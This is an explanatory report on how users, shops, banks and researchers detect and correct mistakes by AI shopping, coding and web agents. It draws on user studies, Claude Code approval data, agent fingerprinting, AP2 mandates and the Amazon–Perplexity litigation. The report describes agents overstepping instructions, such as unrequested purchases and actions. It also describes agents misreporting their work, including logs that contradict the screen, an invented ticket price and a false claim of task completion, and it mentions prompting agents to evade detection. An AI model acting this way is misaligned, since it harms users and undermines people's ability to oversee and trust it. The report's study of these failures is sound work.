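| Error rate | 5% | about 1% | about 56 |
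| Rejection of correct actions | 2% | 0% | 270 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 12% | about 445 |

There were 270 realised errors in January. The log would contain 230 rejections whether, by June, that number had fallen by almost four-fifths, stayed the same or risen by nearly two-thirds.

As an agent becomes more accurate, users have less reason to read its confirmation prompts, so the error rate and the detection rate may fall together. Users who answer out of habit will probably also reject fewer correct actions. A more accurate agent could therefore cause fewer realised errors, or more if users' attention fell far enough.

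A provider can lower the rejection rate by asking for approval more often. If the agent starts to request approval for 5,000 harmless steps, such as opening a menu, and users approve them all, the 230 rejections fall from 2.5% of prompts to 1.6%. The extra prompts take up users' time without stopping any more wrong orders.

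## Whether people notice mistakes in what they approve

The detection rate is hard to observe in ordinary use, so researchers give people an agent's mistakes to check and count how many they stop. In studies where people answer prompts, the rate ranges from 14% for dangerous commands from a coding agent to 76% for office tasks with an unusually informative prompt. Even 76% is well below the 98% detection rate needed for confirmations to prevent 90% of Operator's mistakes.

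### Supervising a day of errands

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and small purchases. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them.

One group had to approve or deny every action. A second group saw prompts for only ten of the necessary actions, because a language model approved the other eight. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount or recipient. The table shows how often people rejected each unrequested action when they saw a prompt for it.

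| Unrequested action | Prompt for everything | Prompts filtered by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 12% | 16% | 0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 65% | 50% | 39% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 65% | 64% | 41% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 65% | 59% | 35% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 79% | 70% | 52% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 68% | 61% | 39% |
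| Read private messages | 65% | 57% | 26% |
| All seven | 60% | 54% | 33% |

The first group also rejected about 6% of the necessary actions, so some rejections in a real log would probably be of necessary actions rather than mistakes.

Some of the approvals may have been deliberate. The phone call was free, and many participants may have welcomed it. Excluding the call, the first group's detection rate is 68%. The insurance and the lounge pass cost only pretend money, so participants may have approved extras they would have refused if they were paying with their own card.

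Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. The second group saw ten prompts instead of 18, and seven of the ten were for unrequested actions, yet it rejected a slightly smaller share of those actions. The third group rejected the smallest share, 33%. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of what the assistant asked about. The 33% leaves out actions that "never" rules blocked automatically, but even with those included, the group stopped only 40% of the unrequested actions.

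### Mistakes that the prompt leaves out

Yan's prompts always stated what the assistant was about to do. In a longer task, an action may be wrong because of something that happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, a few steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless. Similarly, an agent might choose a non-refundable room on one page and, three pages later, ask the user to approve a booking that shows only the hotel, the dates and the price.

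Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each about email, documents and purchasing. Half of the proposed actions broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the prompt showed | Wrong actions rejected | Right actions rejected | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
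| Those details, the original instruction and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

The volunteers caught more wrong actions when they had more information, but they took about twice as long and refused more actions that were fine. The difference between the last two interfaces could be due to chance. When a violation depended on several linked steps, the volunteers missed seven of 30 with each of those two interfaces. The wrong actions in these scenarios came from attacks, such as instructions hidden in a document, but the same mistakes would be just as hard to catch if an agent made them without being attacked.

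The prompt or log can also be false. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise three commercial or publicly available agents. The most common agent error was a mismatch between the action listed and the action taken. In one case the list gave 4 July as the start date of a trip while the screenshot showed 9 July, so a user who read only the list would have approved the wrong date.

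Coding agents and others that work with files often ask users to approve commands whose effects are unclear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with such agents and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script authorises all the code in the script, but the prompt doesn't show that code.

### Checking finished work

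In other experiments, people reviewed what a web agent had already done. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used a computer-use agent for tasks such as adding a pizza to a shopping cart. One participant, who wanted a pizza and two side dishes, believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, although the browser showed only two. In another task, comparing ticket prices for an aquarium, the agent made up a youth price in six of the 12 attempts, and only three of those six participants noticed.

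The third study was more controlled. Participants had about five minutes to decide whether each answer was correct, and they could look things up. Half the answers were wrong. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the ordinary record of the agent's steps, and also 13 of 24 with a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The new interface helped them find errors faster, but when they missed an error with it, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary record. Several participants in the second study had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

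Zhou and colleagues' participants did better, missing an error in only five of 40 trials. Many of the agents' results were so far from the request that anyone would have noticed. In a follow-up experiment, 48 people supervised simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checking at chosen points during a task, rather than only at the end, cut the time per task by 13.5%. Each check also took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to review. The experiment did not measure the share of errors caught.

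*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to steer people into choices they may not want. Twenty-two participants did half of 16 tasks themselves and supervised recordings of Operator for the rest. When supervising, 80% avoided a harmful default setting, compared with 33% when working alone. For a site that hid relevant information, the figures were 33% and 20%. Operator avoided many of the traps by itself, so the supervision figures don't only reflect how often people noticed a problem.

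Participants nearly always examined an action when Operator asked them to confirm it, but they paid less attention to the rest of the page. One accepted the bin bags Operator had chosen and realised only on returning to the site that they might be too small. A confirmation prompt naming the product and price would not have helped much, because the participant needed to compare the bags with the alternatives.

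User accounts cover a wider range of failures. Zhang and colleagues found their 221 Reddit posts by searching for the names of agents and words such as "mistake", then screening 1,850 results. They sorted the problems in the posts and interviews into four stages:

- input, such as misunderstanding the instruction or planning badly
- action, such as clicking the wrong thing or failing to adapt when a page changes
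- output, such as giving an inaccurate or unsuitable result
- feedback, such as handling errors poorly, responding slowly or costing too much

The effects ranged from wasted time to privacy violations and lost trust. Some users responded by watching the agent closely or running it on a separate system. The study can't show how often people notice failures, because people can only post about the ones they noticed. The same problem affects a finding in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), where people who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than people who hadn't. Experience may make failures easier to spot, but people who overlooked one would also say it had never happened to them.

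### Approvals in Claude Code

The largest body of data comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of its permission prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quoted an earlier figure of 93%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, but they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it contains a mistake.

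Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". The testers had no projects of their own to protect, which may have made them careless, but they also knew that somebody was evaluating them. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

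A smaller study suggests that attention can fade quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the visible tests. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. They fixed it in 12 of 24 cases when the previous task had failed visibly, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. When they missed a fault, they usually rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

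Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either told the agent not to ask again about shell commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. In an earlier study of agent autonomy, it found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

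Anthropic suggests that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch. Users who approve every action have less need to interrupt. Only 32% of interruptions gave Claude missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow or doing too much. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found similarly mixed reasons on the web, where people stepped in to correct errors but also to choose a brand of toothpaste they hadn't specified.

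### From coding to shopping

Anthropic warns that its findings from Claude Code may not apply to other products. Approval fatigue should be weaker in shopping. A programmer may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, many for obscure commands, while someone buying shoes may see one a week, with a price in plain language and their own money at stake.

Other differences could make shopping mistakes harder to catch. An experienced programmer can recognise a dangerous command in anyone's project, but only the buyer knows that size 43 is wrong. Programmers can also run tests or restore an earlier version, so a hasty approval often does little harm. They may check more carefully when a mistake would be permanent, as it can be when sending a message.

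Yan's 60% suggests that people catch more mistakes in everyday errands than in coding, but 39% of the actions in that study were unrequested, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. If a shopping agent gets one order in 100 wrong, its users will also approve many correct orders before each mistake, so their detection rate may be closer to the testers'. With 92% recall, prompts would stop about 55% of wrong actions at Yan's detection rate and about 13% at Anthropic's.

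### Absent users and watch mode

A user who has left the room can't notice a mistake until the agent stops. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, found that in 54 of 60, users regained control too late or not at all, because a consequential action had already started or finished. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so this is not the rate across all tasks.

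OpenAI used watch mode to try to keep the user present while Operator worked on sensitive sites. Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page, then showed a request to supervise with two choices, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task". The user could resume the task after returning.

Watch mode limited how long Operator could work unattended on those sites, but it did not ensure that the user was reading the page, understood it or could react before the agent clicked "Send". Fowler had walked away from his computer when Operator bought the eggs, so watch mode either didn't cover Instacart or didn't stop the purchase in time.

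Inactivity is also a poor measure of inattention. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants who fixed a hidden fault spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. OpenAI doesn't specify how Operator detected inactivity. If it relied on mouse and keyboard input, it could have paused while someone was reading carefully and continued while someone idly moved the cursor.

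### Two readings of frequent approval

A 97% approval rate could mean that users have stopped checking or that the agent is usually right. Suppose 1% of Claude Code's proposed commands are wrong. Users would approve 97% of all commands if they caught every wrong one and refused 2% of the correct ones, or if they caught no wrong ones and refused 3% of the correct ones.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. Both explanations can be true if users have stopped checking because the agent is nearly always right.

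Anthropic's experiment supports the first reading for coding, because testers became less likely to reject a dangerous command as the session went on. It doesn't show that many commands in ordinary use are wrong. If users caught only 13.6% of wrong commands and never refused a correct one, a 3% rejection rate would imply that 22% of all commands were wrong. That seems far too high for a tool that people use all day. So most real rejections are probably refusals of acceptable commands, unless users check their own projects much more carefully than the testers checked theirs.

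To find out whether users approve a shopping agent's orders because the orders are right or because they aren't checking, someone other than the user would have to compare a random sample of approved orders with the original instructions. If almost all the orders were right, the high approval rate would mostly reflect the agent's accuracy. If many were wrong in ways the approval prompt had clearly shown, users would not have been checking. The reviewer would also need to ask users whether each order was what they wanted, because some mistakes are visible only to them. Planting known errors in some of the prompts would measure more directly how often users notice mistakes. If users took longer to respond to longer orders, that would also be some evidence that they were reading them.

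## What websites, banks and payment services can see

To blame an agent for a wrong order, an investigator has to show that the agent placed it and that the user had not authorised it. A shop may be certain that an agent placed an order without knowing whether the customer wanted it.

### A shirt the user didn't want to buy

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway, and the user disputes the charge.

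Suppose an agent buys something after the user told it not to. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent provider has a record of the instruction. All three records can be accurate without any of them linking the charge to the instruction. Matching them can also be difficult, because the shop may recognise the provider without knowing which agent placed the order, and the payment service may list the user under a different identifier. If the user gave the agent three shopping tasks that afternoon and one of them allowed a purchase, the time and price might not be enough to tell which task led to the order.

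The shop accepts the order because the agent has valid access to the account. Many sites grant this access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access without sharing a password. The user approves the application once, perhaps weeks earlier for a different task, and the site issues an access token, a piece of data that the application presents with later requests. A token can carry limits, such as permission to read past orders but not to place new ones, but these limits normally apply to the application rather than to each task. The shop receives a token that permits checkout but does not see the instruction not to buy, which stays with the agent provider.

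A browser agent may not need its own token, because the browser usually stores a cookie from the user's last login. A shop then treats whoever controls the browser as the customer. Instacart had no obvious reason to refuse Geoffrey Fowler's egg order, because Operator was using Fowler's login.

Banks have even less information. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asks in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) how a shop could prove that a cardholder authorised a payment started by an agent.

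### Why an agent looks like its user

A website can see a visitor's network address and user-agent string, a short text that gives the browser's name and version. Neither does much to help a website tell an agent from its user when the agent runs in the user's own browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that many agents use browsers built on Chromium, the software underlying Chrome, and so have ordinary user-agent strings. Agents on a home computer also connect from the same network as their users.

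Wang and colleagues tested whether a website could tell them apart in other ways. They built a site with a flight booking form, a shop and a discussion forum, and ran seven agents on it about 1,000 times each. Five were commercial products: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude's browser extension, Comet and Manus. The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers.

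The site recorded details of each browser and device, such as fonts and screen size, along with typing, scrolling and mouse movements. The agents behaved very differently from the students. They jumped the pointer straight to each target and clicked, whereas the students moved it continuously across the page. ChatGPT agent, Atlas and Comet pasted text into fields, and Claude normally filled them without pressing any keys. Manus typed, but averaged only 1.4 milliseconds between keystrokes.

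Wang and colleagues trained classifiers to sort the visits into eight groups, one for each agent and one for people. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how often a classifier's label was right with the share of each group's visits that it found.

| Information used | Tasks included in training | Task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser and device | 0.82 | – |
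| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The near-perfect scores apply only to tasks that the classifier had seen in training. When the researchers left one task out of the training and tested the classifier on it, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Sometimes the classifier may have misclassified one agent as another, which wouldn't matter to a shop that only wanted to know whether a person had placed an order.

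The scores for both kinds of information are probably better than they would be in an ordinary shop. The researchers ran the local agents on three of their own computers, so the device details helped separate those machines from the students'. If a customer lets Claude shop on her laptop, the laptop has the same fonts and screen whether she or Claude is clicking. For agents in the user's own browser, the scores for behaviour alone are probably the better guide.

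The classifier also had to put every visit into one of the eight groups, so it couldn't identify an agent outside those groups as new. Future agents may move the mouse more like people do. Some people's behavior already looks a little like an agent's; for example, a tap on a phone has no continuous pointer movement before it.

Even a low rate of false alarms would distort a shop's count of agent orders. Suppose agents place 1,000 of a shop's 100,000 orders, and a detector flags 95% of the agent orders but also 1% of the human orders. It would flag 950 agent orders and 990 human orders. More than half of the flagged orders would then come from people, and the shop would attribute any mistakes in them to agents.

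People and agents can also share a session. For example, an agent may choose a shirt and a person may then click "Place order". A classifier that labels whole visits could label this visit correctly and still be wrong about who made the purchase. Wang and colleagues' behavioural classifier also needed about three minutes of activity to reach its best score, and by then most of the agents would have finished the task.

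### Asking the agent

A website can also ask visitors whether they are using AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried this with browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity that they told to fill in an online survey about drones. The survey had three versions: an ordinary one, one that asked respondents not to use AI, and one that blocked copying and pasting. Each agent made 90 attempts in February 2026.

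Google's agent refused every time because the consent form indicated that the survey needed answers from real people. Claude finished 35 surveys and Perplexity's agent finished 28. When the survey asked respondents not to use AI, Claude refused all 30 times. Perplexity's agent finished seven of these surveys, each time ticking a box to say it could not guarantee that it would not use AI. In some runs, the researchers told the agents to answer naturally and avoid detection. This instruction made Claude and Perplexity's agent less likely to finish the ordinary survey, apparently by drawing their attention to the need for genuine answers.

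The survey also asked which AI tools, if any, the respondent had used. In 61 of the 63 finished surveys, the agent disclosed using one, although two of those answers wrongly named ChatGPT. The keyboard records also suggested AI use, consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings. Perplexity's agent pasted its answers, so the version that did not allow pasting stopped it completely. Claude entered text without producing any of the usual keyboard events.

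A clinic could easily add a similar question to its forms and have staff check the ones that agents filled in. If an agent had wrongly guessed that a patient didn't smoke, staff might then catch the mistake before it caused trouble. But the question would work only if agents answered honestly, and a user who wanted to hide their use of an agent could tell it to lie. Xu and Malkin tested three agents with simple prompts.

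### Signed requests

Digital signatures are harder to fake than a user-agent string. OpenAI had ChatGPT agent sign every request it sent to a website, using an internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures. The provider keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature over chosen parts of each request, then adds the signature to the request, along with the signer's name (here, ChatGPT) and a description of what the signature covers. The website checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the signed parts or used a different key.

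Apart from the signature, ChatGPT agent's requests could look much like Chrome's, so a shop that read only the user-agent string might have mistaken the agent for a person. The signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's system but does not contain the user's instructions, so it would still have been valid if ChatGPT agent had bought the unwanted shirt.

Signing is also voluntary. Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern among the agents that don't use Web Bot Auth, a bot-identification scheme built on these signatures. Since Atlas is also an OpenAI product, a shop can't assume that all of a company's agents sign their requests. Signing is harder for agents on users' own computers, where a provider can't easily keep a private key secret.

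### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity have been in court over whether an agent must identify itself. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to give Comet's assistant a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and under a similar California law.

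On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order about a week later, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

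On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court's central point was that, on the evidence so far, the customer rather than Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers when Perplexity's assistant shops there, through a browser that connects directly to Amazon. Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and did not set broader principles for AI agents or rule out liability under other laws.

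On 10 September the court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and also blocked Meta's Muse from its store. The amended complaint is the latest reported step in the case.

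The August ruling was about access to Amazon's computers, so it doesn't determine whether a customer authorised a particular order. A court can treat the customer as the visitor to the site even if Comet's assistant chose the wrong shirt. After the ruling, Amazon, the largest American online shop, may be unable to tell which of its orders came from Comet, which would make errors in those orders harder to count. The ruling also gives Perplexity little reason to help Amazon identify those orders.

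### A signed record of what the user approved

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, deals with whether the user authorised a purchase. It records what the user asked for and approved in signed files called mandates. When Google announced the protocol in 2025, it described a purchase with the user present roughly as follows:

1. The user asks for running shoes in size 42, and an intent mandate records the request.
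2. The agent finds a pair and shows the user a cart with the exact item and price.
3. The user approves the cart, and the approval signs a cart mandate.
4. A payment mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

A user who plans to be away can sign a more detailed intent mandate in advance, with limits on things like price and timing. The agent may complete the purchase by itself once it finds something within those limits.

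In a dispute, the mandates can show what the user approved and what information each company received. If the intent mandate specifies size 42 and the agent bought size 43 while the user was away, anyone with both mandates can see the mismatch. If the user had approved a cart containing size 43, the signed mandate would prove only that they approved it, so an overlooked error would look like a deliberate choice.

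In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, describes a larger gap. In Wagman's example, an agent books a family holiday within a $5,000 budget. It chooses non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer that removes the checked bags. Every payment is within the budget and every company delivers what the agent ordered, but the family doesn't get the holiday it asked for.

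Wagman points out that a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest. She wants mandates to record priorities as well as spending limits, such as a rule that the agent must ask before buying anything non-refundable. That rule would have stopped the agent from buying the flights without asking, but users would have to think of such rules in advance, and a family that always stays near the beach might not think to say so.

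AP2 also helps only if both the agent and the shop use it. If the shop in Luitel's example had required a signed mandate, it could have refused to sell the shirt, because the user had never approved a purchase. A computer-use agent can often avoid this check by using the shop's ordinary checkout page with a saved card. That order would have no mandate, but neither would orders people place by hand, so the missing mandate wouldn't show that an agent had acted without permission.

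Luitel adds that AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how an investigator could retrieve it. The protocol also doesn't specify who bears the loss from a wrong purchase.

AP2 covers payments, so it leaves out messages and forms that involve no purchase. It wouldn't have recorded whether Matt Robb allowed Muse to give a Marketplace buyer his address. It also wouldn't record an invented qualification on a job application, because an application produces no cart to sign.

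### Linking the instruction to the action

Luitel outlines a broader system that could also cover forms and messages. Before the agent starts, its provider would turn the user's request into limits that other companies' software could check. For the shirt, the limits might be that the agent can search for up to 15 minutes, can't buy anything and can't pass any purchasing power to another agent. The user would approve the limits, and the provider would sign a record linking them to the user's account, the agent and the task.

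A random task reference would then accompany every request the agent made. At checkout, the shop would check the signed record, find that the task didn't allow purchases, and refuse the order. The shop, the payment service and the provider would each keep the same reference in a record that nobody could alter unnoticed. An investigator could use the reference to match the three records, without relying on the time and price. Because even a random reference lets companies link someone's activity across sites, Luitel wants it to be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

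Turning a request into limits can introduce errors. If the provider's software changes "find a shirt under $30, but don't buy it" to "spend up to $30 on a shirt", a shop that applies the rule correctly will still allow a purchase the user ruled out. Luitel would have the user check the limits first, but that adds another confirmation prompt, and users may miss mistakes in it. He would also keep the original request so that an investigator can compare it with the rule.

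In a draft paper of February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks how an agent could prove its authority, link that authority to a person and produce records that others can verify. But Luitel notes that NIST plans to start with agents inside organisations and address later those that come from untrusted outside sources, such as a shopper's agent at a shop's website.

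### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. It would let users appoint an agent to act for them on large online platforms and would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), covers platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. It would require agents to keep real-time records of their actions and show them to users on request, except records a user had told the agent to delete.

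The draft would also give NIST 180 days to identify or develop technical standards for delegating authority to agents. These would cover limited permissions that users can withdraw, ways to verify an agent's identity, and auditable records of its actions. The bill as introduced keeps the requirements for real-time records and technical standards, according to Luitel, but doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence from the user's instruction to the shop's record.

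Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also points out that the bill expects an agent to enter a platform through a separate interface built for agents, and doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user. Comet's assistant acts as the user on Amazon. The bill also leaves open who would pay when an agent acts without authorisation. If the final law kept the draft's size limit, it would not cover a small clinic or a landlord's website.

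The Senate sent the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Warner introduced it (U.S. Senate, 2026). It has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

### Whether identification would hurt agents

Agent providers have a reason not to identify their agents, because a website that recognises an agent can block it. When Wang and colleagues turned on the internet company Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots, the tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots. Wang and colleagues think Cloudflare probably recognised Manus because it identified itself, so identifying itself may be why it was blocked. The other six agents completed the tasks, including ChatGPT agent, even though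 it identifies itself by signing its requests.

Shops may also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wanted to protect its own AI tools and keep showing customers advertisements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Perplexity with Mozilla and three other organisations. The appeals court thought an injunction would restrict consumers' choice. eBay has also restricted agents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

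One reply is that anonymous agents can also lose access. Mastercard warns that fraud-detection systems may decline agents' purchases because agents may shop at odd hours, from unexpected places or in rapid bursts. A recognised agent might have its purchases approved more easily. This reply is convincing for businesses that welcome agents, such as Worldpay, which is adapting its payment services to them. It is much weaker for Amazon, which had told Perplexity to stay off its site before Comet existed.

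Warner's June draft would combine identification with a right of access. Large platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair and non-discriminatory terms. They could refuse agents that failed to register, repeatedly helped with fraud or no longer had the user's consent. They could also set reasonable security standards, but would have to report any refusal under those standards to the FTC, and the agent's provider could appeal. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* cautions that several conditions for the plan, including protection for privacy and security, are not yet in place.

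Measuring errors doesn't require a shop to recognise an agent before the sale. An agent provider could keep a signed record of each order and show it to an auditor afterwards, when it is too late for the shop to turn the agent away. Using these records would avoid a bias in the sample. If agents identify themselves only where they are welcome, the orders that shops can recognise will come mostly from sites built to work with agents, where mistakes may be less common.

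## Refunds, cancellations and disputes as evidence of error

A customer who finds the wrong shoes in a parcel can ask for a refund even if the shop doesn't know that an agent ordered them. Refunds, cancellations and disputes can therefore reveal errors that neither the agent provider nor the shop noticed at the time. They do so only if someone discovers the error and the other party offers a way to correct it.

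### Why the other party has to agree

A database can discard a set of changes, which programmers call a rollback, until it commits them and makes them permanent. Once a shop's database has committed an order, it can no longer roll the order back, and the order soon leads to changes in other companies' systems. The bank reserves the money, and a warehouse may start packing. Each change then needs its own compensating action. The shop cancels the order, the bank releases the money, and the warehouse puts the goods back on the shelf. A "Cancel order" button only sends a request that the shop has agreed in advance to accept.

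Compensating actions can create new problems. Someone who cancels a flight booked for the wrong date may find that the right one now costs more. An agent that makes the correction takes another state-changing action, which can also go wrong. For example, an agent trying to cancel one of Muse's two hotel bookings in Santa Monica could have cancelled both.

What a user can recover varies widely between five common cases.

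| Agent's action | What the user can recover | Who has to agree | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order not yet shipped | Usually the full price | The shop | Until the shop packs or ships it |
| Non-refundable booking | Nothing by default, perhaps a credit or new dates | The hotel or airline | Usually until the stay or flight |
| Sent email | Nothing after delivery | The recipient, who can only agree to ignore or delete it | A few seconds, if the email service delays sending |
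| Submitted official form | A corrected record, often with the original still on file | The office that received it | From days to years, depending on the form |
| Disclosed address | Nothing | The recipient, who can only promise to delete it | The risk can last until the person moves |

Gmail's "Undo" button works because Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending the message. Official forms often allow much more time for corrections. American taxpayers, for instance, can usually claim a refund by amending a return within three years of filing it. But a correction doesn't automatically reverse decisions that an office has already made using the wrong answer. European privacy law lets people ask companies to erase a disclosed address, but it doesn't apply to a private person who keeps the address for personal use, like the buyer who went to Matt Robb's building.

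The unshipped order is the easiest of the five to reverse and leaves the clearest record. Disclosing the address led to no refund, cancellation or disputed charge. A count based on such records will therefore over-represent easily reversed errors, such as the eight of Operator's 13 errors that OpenAI thought a user could reverse within minutes.

### Mistakes that surface many steps later

A free cancellation period helps only if someone notices the mistake before the period ends. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice and repair their own mistakes. In one example, a user asks for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a restaurant chain. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 model fails to open the order history at step 3 and carries on without it. The mistake becomes visible only at step 43, when the agent falsely reports that it has finished.

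Hu and colleagues joined short computer tasks into longer ones, in which later steps used results from earlier ones. They knew the correct value at every step, so they could trace each failure to the first wrong action the agent had not undone. Six agents produced 619 failed runs on the 100 test tasks. The researchers then recreated the computer's state at 2,250 starting points, each between 0 and 25 steps after the original mistake. Experts had repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes. Each agent resumed its own failed runs with the full history but no warning about the mistake, and could take up to 100 more steps.

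Planning and perception errors, such as misreading a quantity and then using it in an order, accounted for 57.3% of the original mistakes. Badly executed actions accounted for 19.1%. The median mistake took 17 steps to become visible. Of the 602 that became visible during the run, 361 did so only at the last step.

The table shows the range of results across the different starting points.

| Agent | Noticed the mistake | Completed the task in at least one of three tries |
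|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

Of the agents, Claude noticed mistakes most often but seldom repaired them. Agents that recognised a problem often left the damage in place or fixed only part of it. Repairs were harder because the agents kept only the 20 most recent screenshots, so the one that explained a mistake might be gone by the time its effects were visible.

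GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the original short tasks when it started from scratch, again counting the best of three tries. Comparing this with its recovery score exaggerates its difficulty with recovery, because the recovery test uses longer tasks, all of which it had already failed. The results also predate GPT-6 Astra. After Hu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 8,577 examples of successful recovery, it noticed 35.2% of mistakes, up from 19.9%, but still rarely completed the task.

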